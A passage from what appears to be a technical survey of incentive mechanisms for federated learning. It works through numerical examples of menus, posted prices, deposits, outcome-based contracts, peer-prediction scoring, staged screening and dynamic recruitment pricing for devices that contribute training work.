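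Huang and colleagues also compared the workers' menu with a separate price for each type and with a uniform price. Separate prices would leave workers nothing, but every worker would claim to be the least willing type to get the highest price, 5.78 per unit. The scheme would then become a uniform price of 5.78. Workers earned more under that price than under the menu, and the organisation earned less.

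The uniform price is a weak baseline because it was set high enough for the least willing workers to break even, as though they had to supply a fixed amount. Workers who could choose their own amount would supply something at any price above 0.1, so a much lower price might have served the organisation better. The upper-level comparisons are also weak, because the best pool is compared with a random smaller pool and an arbitrary pool of 10, neither of which could beat it.

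The method also requires organisations to announce their costs. An organisation could gain by understating them, because the server would then expect more data for its money and offer a larger pool.

### A decision table

The table assumes that the server can check how much work each device has done. When several conditions hold at once, the choice between a menu and a price should usually depend on how large the errors in the cost estimates are likely to be.

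| Condition | Scheme to prefer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Costs well known, server wants profit | Menu, paying slightly more than the formulas require | Highest profit, with protection against small errors |
| Costs well known, shares of types uncertain | The same menu | Errors in the shares cost little |
| Costs poorly known, or unforeseen types likely | Posted price, adjusted by trial | Devices reduce their work instead of refusing |
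| Several private costs, some not modelled | Posted price | Each device takes its own costs into account |
| Server waits for the slowest device | One package or a common deadline | No pay for speed that the server cannot use |
| Fixed sum to spend, several similar devices | Reward pool | The bill is certain |
| Individual costs are sensitive | Short menu | A choice reveals only a broad group |
| Server needs only to cover its expenses | Price equal to the value of a unit, with a deduction | Largest total gain |
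| Organisations hire workers with hidden types | Pool for organisations, menu for workers | Each method handles a different problem |

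## Paying for work the server cannot see

Until now, the server in the running example could check how much work each device did. If it has to rely on what devices report, prices and menus both fail. At a price of 6 per unit, a device can do nothing and claim any number of units. Under the menu, both types can sign up for 12 units, do nothing and collect 80. The incentive constraints don't prevent this, because they assume that each device does the work it signs up for. The menu at least limits the loss to 80 per device. A reward pool limits the total bill, but honest devices lose their share to whoever claims the most.

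Devices can easily misreport the things that servers most often pay for. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes devices that train on a small dataset and claim a large one, misstate the resources they used, or pass off spam as good data. Organisations can cheat too. Nakamura (2026) points out in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* that legal contracts between organisations do not prove that the agreed training took place.

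In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), Witt, Toyoda and colleagues argue that when devices self-report, a selfish device does best by skipping training and claiming the best possible result. They list the schemes of Kang, Ding, Feng, and Jiang and Wu among those that rely on such reports. Secure hardware could prove what a device had run, but they doubt that phones and small sensors could support it.

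### How good the checks must be

Kang and colleagues rely on blacklisting and withheld pay to deter misbehaviour, but their profit formulas include neither the chance of detecting it nor the cost of checking for it. *Asynchronous Federated Learning with Incentive Mechanism Based on Contract Theory* (2023) mentions moral hazard and specifies an effort level in each package, but its constraints only stop a device from choosing the wrong package. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that devices may train with little effort after signing, and that the server may delay or refuse payment.

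This assumption matters a lot in the running example. Suppose the server catches an idle device with probability d and pays it nothing. A low-cost device keeps 8 if it does its 12 units and expects 80(1 − d) if it idles, so it works only if d is at least 90%. A high-cost device keeps nothing from honest work, so with any chance of escaping detection it will sign for the larger package and idle. Blacklisting doesn't deter it, because future contracts would leave it nothing either.

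At a posted price of 6, honest devices keep half their pay as surplus, so a 50% detection rate is enough to deter cheating, provided that an idle device can't claim more units than an honest one would supply. The server earns more with a menu than with a single price because the menu leaves devices less surplus, but they then have less to lose by cheating.

A deposit can make up the difference. A deposit of 80 removes the gain from idling if the server catches half of all idle devices, but the deposit has to be 720 if it catches only a tenth. Deposits also make mistaken accusations more expensive for honest devices. With a deposit of 80 and a 5% chance of wrongly failing the check, an honest high-cost device would lose 4.8 on average, so it would refuse the contract unless the server paid it more.

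### Paying for results

A server that cannot see the work can pay for what the work produces. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three levels of effort, in which the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the buyer. Here the buyer is the server and the worker is a device:

| Effort | Cost to device | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
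| Some | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Full | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

If the server could see effort, it would pay 2 for full effort and keep 4 on average. If it sees only the result, the best contract pays 3 for a result worth 7 and nothing otherwise. The device then earns 2.5 on average with full effort and 1.5 with some effort, which leaves it 0.5 after costs in both cases. By convention, a device that is indifferent chooses what is better for the server, here full effort, and the server keeps 3.5 on average.

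The server should not pay for a result worth 1, because that result is three times as likely after some effort as after full effort. If the server also paid 1 for it, the device would switch to some effort and the server would keep only 2.

Under a linear contract, a 25% share is just enough to get some effort from the device, and the server keeps three-quarters of 4, which is 3. A 50% share is just enough to get full effort, and the server keeps half of 6, which is also 3. No other share earns the server more.

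#### How much a fixed share can lose

As noted earlier, the best contract can earn at most n times as much as the best fixed share when there are n possible actions. Dütting and colleagues give two other limits on this ratio. In the worst case, it grows in proportion to log H if the highest expected reward is H times the lowest, and in proportion to log C if the highest cost is C times the lowest.

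In the worst case for paying the worker a share of the result's value, three actions might produce results worth 1, 100 and 10,000 on average and cost the worker 0, 98.01 and 9,997.02. To get the most valuable result, the buyer has to give the worker 99.99% of its value, keeping only 1. The best share for each of the other actions also leaves the buyer with 1. A more complicated contract could earn the buyer nearly 3. One device's choice between one training pass and five is unlikely to involve such extremes, so the loss in federated learning is probably much smaller.

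#### Why a share survives poor information

To find the best contract, the server must know the chance of each result after each action. Paying a share of the result's value requires less information because the server and the device both gain when the result is worth more. Suppose the device in the example has a trick unknown to the server. With a 50% share, the device could keep 1 by making full effort, so it will use the trick only if that leaves it at least 1. The result must then be worth at least 2 on average, so the server also keeps at least 1. Under the contract that pays 3 for the top result, the device might use a trick that costs it nothing and produces that result only one time in six. The server would then keep as little as 0.67.

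Dütting and colleagues report two general theorems of this kind. A linear contract gives the best guaranteed profit when the buyer knows only some of the actions available to the worker. The same is true when the buyer knows every action's cost and average reward but not the probabilities of particular results.

A share is also easier to learn by trial, because the server loses only a little if it pays slightly too much. Over S rounds, its total loss compared with the best share can grow as slowly as roughly S^(2/3). For arbitrary contracts with ten possible results, the total loss can grow at least as fast as S^(11/12), so the average loss per round would hardly fall.

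### The test behind the payment

In *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (2023), Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues use a linear contract to pay a worker who collects data and trains a model. The buyer cannot see how much data the worker collected, so it pays in proportion to the model's accuracy on a test. They prove that such a contract can earn the buyer at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what it would earn if it knew everything. If the model's avoidable error falls in proportion to the amount of data, the figure is 75%, and the worker collects half the ideal amount.

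One test example is enough for this guarantee. The buyer can pay a fixed sum if the model gets that example right and nothing if it gets it wrong. The worker's average pay then depends only on the model's true accuracy. This assumes the worker cares only about average pay and cannot see the test in advance. The buyer also has to know what data costs and how quickly more of it improves accuracy, but in some cases doesn't need to know the best achievable accuracy.

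Under Tian and colleagues' contract, a device that fails the accuracy test loses its registration fee. In their experiment, a model that was 93% accurate on a device's own data scored only 46% on the server's test, because the device's data covered a narrower range. They set pass marks between 23% and 41%. By their formula, the device type with the narrowest data would still pass only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for the type with the broadest. The fees and rewards account for this on average, but an honest owner who lost the fee four times out of five might well give up.

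Once pay depends on a score, devices also have a reason to raise the score without improving the model. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) suggest combining public tests with private or randomised ones, and spending a limited audit budget on the participants with the most scope for manipulation. The server therefore needs representative test data that devices haven't seen. It also has to inspect individual updates, which it cannot do if privacy protection lets it see only their sum.

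### Many devices, one model

Paying every device a share of the finished model's value would avoid testing them individually, but it works badly for large groups. Suppose a successful model is worth 100, and each of ten devices can add five percentage points to the chance of success at a cost of 1. Each device adds 5 on average but receives only its share of that 5, so it needs a share of at least 20% to cover its cost. All ten would need 200%. The server earns most by paying only two or three devices, which leaves it 6, although work by all ten would produce a total gain of 40 after costs.

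Under the general rule given by Dütting and colleagues, a device needs a share equal to its cost divided by the value its own work adds. A phone among millions adds almost nothing to the finished model, so it would need an enormous share.

The server could instead estimate each device's contribution with the *Shapley value*, which averages the improvement a device brings over every order in which the devices might join. This also requires a test, and the exact calculation is slow. Witt and colleagues count 3,628,800 retrainings for ten devices, one for each possible order. Training one model for each of the 1,024 possible groups of devices would be enough, but this is still impractical for a large model.

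### When both sides can shirk

In *The Force of Compensation, A Multi-stage Incentive Mechanism Model for Federated Learning*, Xu, Nanda and colleagues consider a setting where neither side can see how hard the other works, but both can check the model at the end of each stage. In their example, an association of hospitals supplies lung scans to a company that builds a model to find possible tumours. The hospitals pay the company, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

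Before training starts, the hospitals and the company agree on a reward for the company after each successful stage. A failure ends the project. The chance of success depends on both sides' efforts, and each side weighs the cost of its effort against its gain from this stage and later ones. Late rewards motivate the company more cheaply than early ones because it must succeed at every earlier stage to collect them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the hospitals should pay nothing at first and, after a certain stage, give the company all the value that training adds.

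In the simulation, three successful stages are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the hospitals. The recommended rewards are 0, 0.41 and 3, which leave the hospitals an expected profit of 0.361. The company receives all the gain from the final stage, so the hospitals do no work in it, even though the contract is meant to motivate both sides. With the same formulas, rewards of 0, 0.76 and 1.5 would be better, giving the hospitals 0.477 and raising the chance of completing all three stages from 10% to 13%.

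The derivation is wrong because it calculates the company's gain from a higher reward without accounting for the hospitals' response. A higher reward for the company makes the hospitals work less, which lowers the company's chance of being paid. The simulation varied only the first two rewards, so it didn't reveal the error. The case for paying late still holds, but the advice to give away the whole value of the later stages does not.

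The contract doesn't require measuring effort, but both sides have to agree on whether a stage succeeded. If the hospitals could declare failure and still keep the improved model, they would avoid paying the reward, and a large final reward makes this more tempting. Xu and colleagues also treat the hospitals as one party, so their contract doesn't address free riding among them.

### Comparing devices with one another

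*Peer prediction* scores participants by how their reports correlate, without checking them against a correct answer. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2026) explains how to apply it to federated learning. The reports can be labels for a shared set of images or the devices' updates to the model. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* (KFCA), the method of Witt and colleagues, works with either. For updates, it uses only whether each device's update raises or lowers a parameter.

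The server pairs devices at random. A device gains a point when it agrees with its partner about the same parameter, and loses a point when its report on one parameter matches its partner's report on a different one. The deduction cancels agreement that would happen by chance. Suppose "up" and "down" are equally common and honest devices are right 80% of the time. They agree about the same parameter 68% of the time and about different parameters 50% of the time, so they average 0.18. A device that guesses or always reports "up" averages 0, and one that reverses every honest answer averages −0.18.

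An earlier method, Correlated Agreement, gave full pay to a device that reversed its answers. It also had to estimate correlations from everyone's reports before it could pay anyone.

#### What the method assumes

KFCA requires matching reports to be more common than chance and mismatched reports to be less common than chance. It also assumes that devices make errors independently and that their owners care only about average pay minus cost. Finally, it requires that fewer than half the devices reverse their answers. If 30% do so in the example above, an honest device's score falls from 0.18 to 0.072, and at 50% it reaches zero.

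The model also treats effort as all or nothing. A score can help separate training from idling, but the server can't use it to determine whether a device supplied 12 units or 4, so the score cannot replace the measurement a menu needs.

#### The experiments

Witt and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning language models for general text, finance, medicine and code. Each test used 10 or 20 devices, with two taking part in each of ten rounds. Honest updates scored between about 0.21 and 0.45. Reversed updates scored between −0.37 and −0.46, while empty and random ones scored about zero. The tests favoured the method because every device had an equal amount of similar data.

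In a separate test, five devices trained on handwritten digits, each with a very different mix. Honest updates still scored higher than reversed ones, but only narrowly (0.039 versus −0.039). If one device had only one kind of example and its partner only another, both would score about zero however hard they worked. This is a serious limitation for federated learning, where the server may most need a device with unusual data.

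With ten devices and a small digit model, KFCA's scores were closer on average to exact Shapley values than Correlated Agreement's, and took far less time to compute. Witt and colleagues also used KFCA on a production line for circuit boards, where five sites trained a model on 672 images to spot missing parts. One site with poor data received a lower score. None of these experiments tested how owners would respond to being paid by score.

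#### What devices can still exploit

The server needs no test answers, and the version based on updates needs no shared dataset either. But the server must see the direction of each device's update, which again conflicts with showing it only the sum of the updates.

A device can also skip training and resend an old update. In the language-model tests, older updates earned less, but recent ones still earned something. Witt and colleagues conclude that devices have no rational reason to cheat, because no form of cheating scored higher than honest training. Their argument leaves out the cost of training. Suppose honest training scores 0.4, an old update scores 0.2, and the server pays 10 per point. If training costs 3, an honest device keeps 1 and a cheating one keeps 2. The server would have to pay more than 15 per point to make honest training the better choice.

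Even then, a device's score depends on its partners' effort. If the others stop training, their reports carry no information, so an honest device earns nothing for its work and has no reason to continue either.

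## Signing before or after a device knows its costs

The menus so far are designed for devices that know their own costs when they choose a package, but often a device won't know them yet. A phone owner who agrees at noon to train a model overnight can't be sure how good the battery and connection will be, or whether the phone will be busy with something else. If owners keep to the deal, the server can earn more by having them sign at noon than it could with any menu offered at midnight. To isolate the effect of timing, suppose again that the server can check the work.

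### Three moments of signing

The participation constraint depends on whether a device signs before or after it learns its cost. The incentive constraints are the same in both cases, because the device still decides how much work to do once it knows its cost.

A device that signs after learning c compares its pay with its actual cost, so the server has to satisfy a separate constraint for each type, as in the original menu.

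A device that signs before learning c can only go by the average. In the running example it has an even chance of either cost, so it accepts if

½(t₁ − q₁²/2) + ½(t₂ − q₂²) ≥ 0

The server can now let a device lose money when its cost turns out to be high, as long as the device gains enough when its cost is low.

Devices can also sign a new contract each round. Tian and colleagues propose offering a new set every round, with a slightly stricter accuracy test each time. If a device knows its cost for the round when it signs, both separate constraints apply in every round. If the owner can't foresee the costs, a single contract for 100 rounds has to satisfy only one constraint, on the average over all the rounds. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya similarly distinguish one-shot contracts from repeated ones, which both sides may accept or reject again after amendments.

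### An entry fee in the running example

Suppose devices sign before learning their cost c. The server pays 12 per unit, a unit's full value to the server, and charges each device 54 to join.

| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 12 | 6 |
| Pay | 144 | 72 |
| Cost of the work | 72 | 36 |
| Entry fee | 54 | 54 |
| Device ends up with | +18 | −18 |

A device breaks even on average, so it is willing to sign. The server makes no profit on the work but keeps the fee, so it earns 54 from every device, the full-information benchmark. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) describes this arrangement as selling the benefit of the relationship for a fixed payment.

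If devices sign after learning their costs, the server can deduct at most 36 at this price without losing the high-cost ones. If they sign before learning their costs, that limit disappears, and a plain price with a fee does as well as the best menu, so the server no longer needs separate packages.

Early signing earns the server 6 more per device than the 48 it gets from the menu. Of that gain, 4 is the average rent that devices would have kept under the menu. If the server still offered the menu later, owners would rather wait and keep that rent, so the server could charge at most 50 for early entry and would gain only 2. To gain the full 6, it has to turn latecomers away, which is awkward if new devices keep arriving during training.

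Laffont and Martimort note that early signing reaches the benchmark only if the efficient amount of work for better types is at least as high as for worse ones. The model of Kang and colleagues doesn't meet this condition. In it, an informed server would have devices with worse data run slightly faster, so a menu of speeds would fall short of the benchmark even if devices signed early.

### Holding devices to the deal

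If the server deducted the 54 from a device's pay at the end, a high-cost device would receive 18 for work that costs it 36, so it would quit. Only the low-cost half would remain, and the server would earn 27 per device that signed.

The server could improve the terms so that no device wants to quit, but then each type has to break even at its actual cost. These are the same constraints as when devices sign after learning their costs, so the server can do no better than the original menu, which earns 48. The general result goes back to Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts*, which studied an agent on whom the other party can impose only limited penalties. According to *The Benefits of Sequential Screening* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2011), an agent who learns its cost after signing but cannot bear a loss gets the same contract as one who knew its cost before signing.

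Collecting the fee in advance would solve the problem. A high-cost device that has already paid 54 makes 36 by working and nothing by quitting, so it does the task. But the device's owner must have the cash up front and trust the server not to take the fee and cancel the task.

A deposit that the server returns after the work can be much smaller. If the server takes the fee out of the final pay, a deposit of 18 is enough to keep a high-cost device from leaving. With fixed packages, a deposit of 9 is enough for both types of device. The server can offer 81 for 12 units and 27 for 6 units, so that a low-cost device gains 9 and a high-cost device loses 9. The server still earns 54 on average.

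Laffont and Martimort also work out the best contract when the agent can bear only a limited loss. Applied to the running example, their result shows what smaller deposits would achieve:

| Deposit | Larger package | Smaller package | Server earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 units for 80 | 4 units for 16 | 48 |
| 2 | 12 units for 78 | 4 units for 14 | 50 |
| 4 | 12 units for 76 | 4 units for 12 | 52 |
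| 6.25 | 12 units for 78.25 | 5 units for 18.75 | 53.5 |
| 9 | 12 units for 81 | 6 units for 27 | 54 |

For deposits up to 4, the server cuts both payments by the amount of the deposit. It uses any deposit above 4 to enlarge the smaller package. A deposit of 4 yields two-thirds of the gain from early signing, so the server has little reason to insist on the full 9 if owners resist it.

Some blockchain designs already take deposits. In *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025), a participant whose failure stops a round from finishing loses 10% of its stake. At that rate, a device would need a stake of 90 to have 9 at risk. The rule also can't distinguish a device that quit from one that lost its connection, as phones often do. Owners would want compensation for the risk of losing money by accident.

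### Owners who know something in advance

The entry fee of 54 is based on the assumption that all owners expect the same costs when they sign. But an owner who charges the phone at home every night can expect a lower cost than one who travels often.

*Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 2000) analyses this situation for a seller whose customers know only how likely they are to want the product. The seller screens them in stages by having them first choose a contract based on what they expect, then decide whether to use it when they know more.

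An earlier version, by Courty and Li (1998), has an airline example. Half the potential passengers are leisure travellers, who value a ticket at $600 for certain. The other half are business travellers, who value it at $1,000 if their trip goes ahead and at nothing if it doesn't, with even odds. If the airline waits until everyone knows their plans, its best price is $600, which earns $450 per potential passenger before the small cost of carrying them. If it sells earlier, it can offer one ticket for $600 with no refund and another for $1,000 with a full refund. Leisure travellers take the first, business travellers take the second, and the airline earns $550. (Courty and Li give the figures as almost $600 and $800, which would be right if the two groups were equally common among the people who actually fly.)

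Their general result for two groups assumes that each customer wants at most one ticket, that nobody minds risk, and that customers can get money back only on the terms of their own contract. It also assumes that business travellers either tend to value the ticket more than leisure travellers do, or have the same average value with more uncertainty. The airline should then set the business refund equal to the cost of carrying a passenger, so that business travellers fly exactly when the trip is worth more than it costs. It distorts only the leisure ticket, by an amount that depends on how informative customers' early knowledge is about their eventual value. Uncertainty that affects everyone equally does not change that amount.

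The running example can show how much this would matter to a server. Suppose half the owners have a 75% chance of a low cost, the other half have a 25% chance, and only the owners know which group they belong to. The best scheme offers two contracts before costs are known:

- 12 per unit, with an entry fee of 57.94, for owners who expect low costs.
- A later choice between 12 units for 79.59 and 4.5 units for 17.72, for the rest.

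The server earns 50.6 per device, so early signing is now worth 2.6 instead of 6. Sorting the owners accounts for only about 0.2 of that gain, because the server would still earn 50.4 if it gave every owner the same later choice between 12 units for 80.64 and 4.8 units for 20.16. A server in this position could reasonably offer all owners one contract.

### A right to withdraw

Krähmer and Strausz (2015), in *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, change one assumption in this theory by letting the buyer cancel for a full refund after learning what the product is worth. European Union law gives online shoppers such a right for two weeks. With this right, the seller's best contract is a single posted price with no fee, the same as if buyers had known their values from the start.

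A buyer whose value turns out to equal the price gains nothing from the purchase, so they would cancel to get back any fee they had paid. The seller therefore can't charge fees. To get some buyers to accept a higher price than others, she would have to pay them. She does better by dropping those contracts and offering everyone the lowest price on her list that still covers her cost. More sales then go through, and no buyer is better off than before.

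The proof assumes a single item, parties who don't mind risk, and a cost that everyone knows. In the manuscript, Krähmer and Strausz (2014) also assume that every buyer has the same range of possible values and that the probabilities of those values meet a regularity condition. Other assumptions can reverse the result. Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2020), in *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints*, establish when a single price is best and when a menu of quantities does better. Heumann (2020), in *Supplement to “Information design and sequential screening with ex post participation constraint”*, gives an example in which an agent learns in two steps and staged screening earns more than the best single-stage contract.

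The 2011 version by Krähmer and Strausz is closer to federated learning because a supplier learns its cost after signing and may quit. They conclude that staged screening helps only because it loosens the participation constraint. The same holds in the running example, although its devices choose how much to supply. If both groups of owners may quit freely, the server does best by offering all of them the original menu, and its profit falls from 50.6 to 48.

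A small non-refundable payment does not make staged screening worthwhile again. Krähmer and Strausz show that the seller should collect it from every buyer and keep the price unchanged, much as the server does with deposits of up to 4. If buyers can make a large enough non-refundable payment, the right to cancel no longer matters.

#### Withdrawing data after training

A device's owner may also want to withdraw after training. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning*, study owners who learn only after training how unusual their data is, and therefore how much privacy they have given up. An owner may then have the data's influence removed from the model, which is called *unlearning*, but must return the whole reward. Without that rule, every owner could collect the reward and then leave.

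A device that leaves does not recover its training cost, so that cost partly serves as a deposit. The server can also pay valuable devices to stay. The model assumes that the server fully knows their costs by that stage, so the server pays them just enough to match what they would get by leaving, and they gain nothing by threatening to leave.

In the running example, a right to quit can only hurt the server, but here it can also help. When devices withdraw, those that remain have to do extra training to remove the withdrawn data, and if this is expensive, the server does better to forbid withdrawal. But devices that can't withdraw may mind the loss of privacy more and demand more pay at the start, and if this effect is large, the server does better to allow withdrawal. The devices prefer the opposite rule to the server, because their hidden costs let them earn more when the server has larger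 costs to compensate.

### Owners who dislike risk or have no cash

With the entry fee, a device has an even chance of ending up 18 ahead or 18 behind. An owner who dislikes risk will accept that gamble only if the fee is lower. If the fee has to fall by more than 6, the server earns less than 48 and would do better to wait and offer the menu.

Fixed packages help because they expose the owner to a smaller gamble. Under the exponential formula that Laffont and Martimort use for attitudes to risk, an owner who needs 11.3 to accept an even chance of winning or losing 18 needs only 3.6 when the stake is 9. The server would earn 42.7 from the price with a fee, and 50.4 from the two packages after raising both payments by 3.6. It could earn 51.7 by also reducing the smaller package to about 4.8 units, which narrows the gap between the owner's good and bad outcomes.

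Laffont and Martimort prove that, in general, the server should leave the package for low-cost devices at its efficient size and shrink the one for high-cost devices. For an owner who can't tolerate any loss, the contract becomes the original menu.

A longer contract spreads the risk if costs vary independently from round to round. Over 100 rounds, an owner would pay 5,400 in entry fees and typically end up about 180 ahead or behind. But an owner whose cost is high for a lasting reason, such as an old battery, would lose 18 each round, or 1,800 in total.

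Lack of cash is a separate problem. Dütting and colleagues assume *limited liability*, meaning that payments to the worker can't be negative. This rules out collecting an entry fee in advance, but it allows the packages of 12 units for 81 and 6 units for 27, because neither asks the owner for money. A high-cost device would still have to do work costing 36 for a payment of 27. Without a deposit, the server would need another way to keep the device from quitting, such as withholding pay from earlier rounds.

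### Phones and hospitals

A phone owner's legal position is probably closer to a shopper's or an employee's than to a contractor's. Krähmer and Strausz point out that California bars employers from demanding cash bonds, with some exceptions, and that German law stops employers from keeping unpaid wages when a worker resigns. But contractors commonly post performance bonds, which they get back when they finish the job. Courts can still reduce a disproportionate penalty. These rules suggest where a regulator might start, though none was written for federated learning.

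The payments are also too small to justify suing an owner who quits. In *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, those who receive the model pay between a tenth of a cent and one cent per round, and each phone owner gets only a share of that. An owner can always quit by switching the phone off or deleting the app. Payment schemes should therefore be designed for owners who can quit freely, and the server should make its offer when the phone is already charging and idle, because the owner then knows most of what the work will cost.

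A hospital can sign an enforceable contract, put down a deposit and absorb a loss. It also has more to learn about its costs after signing, because the staff time needed to clean records and obtain approvals is hard to predict. If the hospital wants the finished model, the server can refuse to supply it if the hospital quits, which may discourage quitting as effectively as a cash deposit. Early signing is much more realistic for hospitals, though the contract would need an exception for data the hospital is legally required to withdraw.

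## Paying devices that arrive at different times

Phones become available one by one, as their owners plug them in. Timing matters when the value of a device's work depends on when it joins, or when the server needs a minimum number of devices before it can begin. It doesn't matter in the running example, where a unit of work is worth 12 whenever the server gets it, so the server could offer every arrival the same terms.

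### Recruiting first or admitting devices during training

A server can sign up all its devices before training, or it can start training immediately and admit devices as they arrive. Google's system takes the second approach and picks new phones for every round.

Recruiting devices before training starts leaves less time for training. If the model has to be ready in 50 hours, ten hours of recruitment leave 40 for training. The data on devices recruited early may also go out of date before training starts, which matters for a keyboard model that has to suggest new words.

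Admitting devices during training causes its own problems. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes them in a 40-day run that trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters on volunteers' machines over the internet. The machines supplied computing power but not private data, so this was not strictly federated learning. The run had 330 contributed machines, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. A newcomer first had to download the current state of its part of the model, and that copy was out of date by the time the machine started work. Many arrivals at once could also disrupt the network the machines used to find one another. The operators therefore admitted newcomers gradually from a queue and had them download the model while they waited. The model's training error ended close to that of a comparison run in a data centre, so a system built for late arrivals can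 handle many of them.

A device that arrives late may also miss the *critical learning period*, which *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (2021) defines as an early phase in which too little training does damage that later training cannot repair. The paper tests for such a period by giving every device only part of its data for the first M rounds and all of it afterwards. If a larger M lowers the final accuracy however long training continues, the early rounds were critical. The effect appeared across several models and datasets, though Nguyen and colleagues note that its cause is still unclear.

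The server should pay later recruits more if early recruits sit idle until training starts, because the early recruits' data loses value as it ages. But if early recruits start work immediately, the server should pay them more, since work done during a critical period early in training may be worth more than anything later recruits contribute.

### A price that rises during recruitment

Wang, Zheng and Duan (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing for Client Recruitment in Federated Learning*, study a server that recruits devices before training begins. They divide time into short slots. At most one device arrives in each slot, with a known probability. The server announces a price for taking part in all of training. Each device knows its own cost, but the server knows only that costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. An arriving device joins if the price covers its cost.

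Recruitment runs over n slots, numbered 0 to n − 1, and recruited data keeps a share r of its value from one slot to the next. If a device brings s units of data in slot t, they are equivalent to rⁿ⁻ᵗs units when training starts.

Wang and colleagues take the model's error to be 1/√(BD) + 1/D, where B is the total data left at that point and D is the number of training rounds. An extra unit of data reduces the error by 1/(2√D·B^(3/2)). Because costs are spread evenly from zero, the chance that a device accepts is proportional to the price, just as contributions are in the running example. The best price is therefore again half of what the server is buying:

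p(t) = rⁿ⁻ᵗs / (4√D·B^(3/2))

Only the power of r changes from slot to slot, so each price is 1/r times the one before. If data keeps 90% of its value per slot, the price rises by about 11% per slot, and the tenth price is about 2.6 times the first. If data doesn't age, the price stays the same.

The same reasoning works for menus. Suppose that devices in the running example sign up over ten slots, and that a unit of work is worth 12 from a device that signs in the last slot and 10% less for each slot before that. The best price is then 6 in the last slot, 5.4 in the one before, and 2.3 in the first. The best menu shrinks in the same proportions, from 12 and 4 units in the last slot to about 4.6 and 1.5 in the first. The server's average profit per arriving device is:

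| Scheme | Same terms in every slot | Terms that change each slot |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Menu | 20.4 | 22.2 |

Changing the terms over time adds 9% under either scheme, and the menu still does 78% better than the price. In this example, a server would gain far more by replacing its price with a menu than by varying the price over time.

A rising price also gives devices a reason to wait. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a device decides once, when it arrives. In the example, a phone owner who could come back later would earn 6 per unit in the last slot instead of 2.3 in the first. A fixed price would remove the incentive to wait but reduce the server's profit by 8%, a loss that may well be worth accepting.

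Recruits in this model also never leave. They only commit at first, and bear no cost until training begins. In practice, an early recruit who saw the price rise could drop out and sign up again.

Data on phones may not age in this way either. A phone that signs up on Monday for training on Friday keeps collecting data until then. If it trains on the data it holds on Friday, its early arrival does no harm, so the server has no reason to raise the price.

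### When to stop recruiting

A longer recruitment phase brings in more data but leaves fewer rounds. With T slots in total and τ slots per round, D = (T − n)/τ. Wang and colleagues substitute the best prices into the server's total cost, which is the sum of its payments and the model's error. The result simplifies to

(5/4)·(4bτ/(αs²WD))^(1/5) + 1/D

where α is the chance of an arrival in each slot, b is the highest cost per slot of training, and W = r² + r⁴ + … + r²ⁿ. The first term combines the payments with the error from limited data. The second is the error from having few rounds.

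Each extra recruitment slot raises W by less than the one before and leaves 1/τ fewer rounds. The server should stop recruiting when another slot would raise the total cost. If a single round takes long enough, the server should recruit for only one slot.

For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues set α = 0.5, b = 1, s = 1, τ = 0.5 and r = 0.5. Under the formula, the server then recruits for three of the 50 slots and trains for the other 47. If r were 0.9, it would recruit for ten.

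They report that the changing price always beat the best fixed price, by a margin that grew with the total time. The server could choose a fixed price as its schedule, so the best schedule can't do worse than a fixed price, and only the size of the margin matters. By their formulas, with 50 slots, a fixed price costs the server 5.1% more if the server recruits for the same three slots. If the server can choose when to stop, it recruits for two slots, and the fixed price costs 2.6% more. At r = 0.9, the difference falls to about 1.5%.

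A more serious problem is that, under these settings, there is a 94% chance that no device joins. In the last recruitment slot, the server offers about 3.4, while 47 slots of training cost the average device 23.5. Only about 7% of arriving devices would accept that offer, and earlier offers are even lower.

The formula calculates the error from the expected amount of data, which here is about 2% of what one device holds, so it doesn't reflect that a server with no devices has no model. Part of the problem is that Wang and colleagues add the error to the payments one for one, which gives accuracy very little monetary value. A server that valued accuracy more would offer higher prices, but they would still rise by 1/r per slot until they reached the highest cost of any device.

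The schedule also doesn't adjust for which devices have already joined. It depends on the time left and the expected number of arrivals, so a server that has recruited no devices by the last slot offers the same price as one that has already recruited some. A better schedule would raise the price after a run of refusals.

Wang and colleagues extend the model to devices that differ in data size and speed. The server offers each type a price proportional to its data size, capped at the most that any device of that type would need. If the server invites a slow type, it should invite every faster type too, because those devices can finish while it waits for the slow ones. With five types, the server therefore has to compare only five groups instead of every possible combination.

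In one simulation, training time was proportional to data size. The server invited all five device types when they held 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of data, but only the smallest when they held 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 units, since the others would have slowed every round. To set these prices, the server has to know each device's data size and speed, so only the device's cost is hidden from it.

### A bonus for starting early

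The scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, called Right Reward Right Time (R3T), pays devices more for working in the critical learning period. Each package in its menu fixes an effort e, a joining round t and a payment:

R = w + θh(t)e

Here w is a basic salary and θ is the device's type, a measure of how capable it is. The factor h(t) is the reward for joining early. During the critical period it is

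h(t) = 1 + ϑ/ln(2t)

and afterwards it is 1. The constant ϑ sets the size of the bonus. If ϑ is 1, h is 2.44 in round 1, 1.72 in round 2 and 1.33 in round 10.

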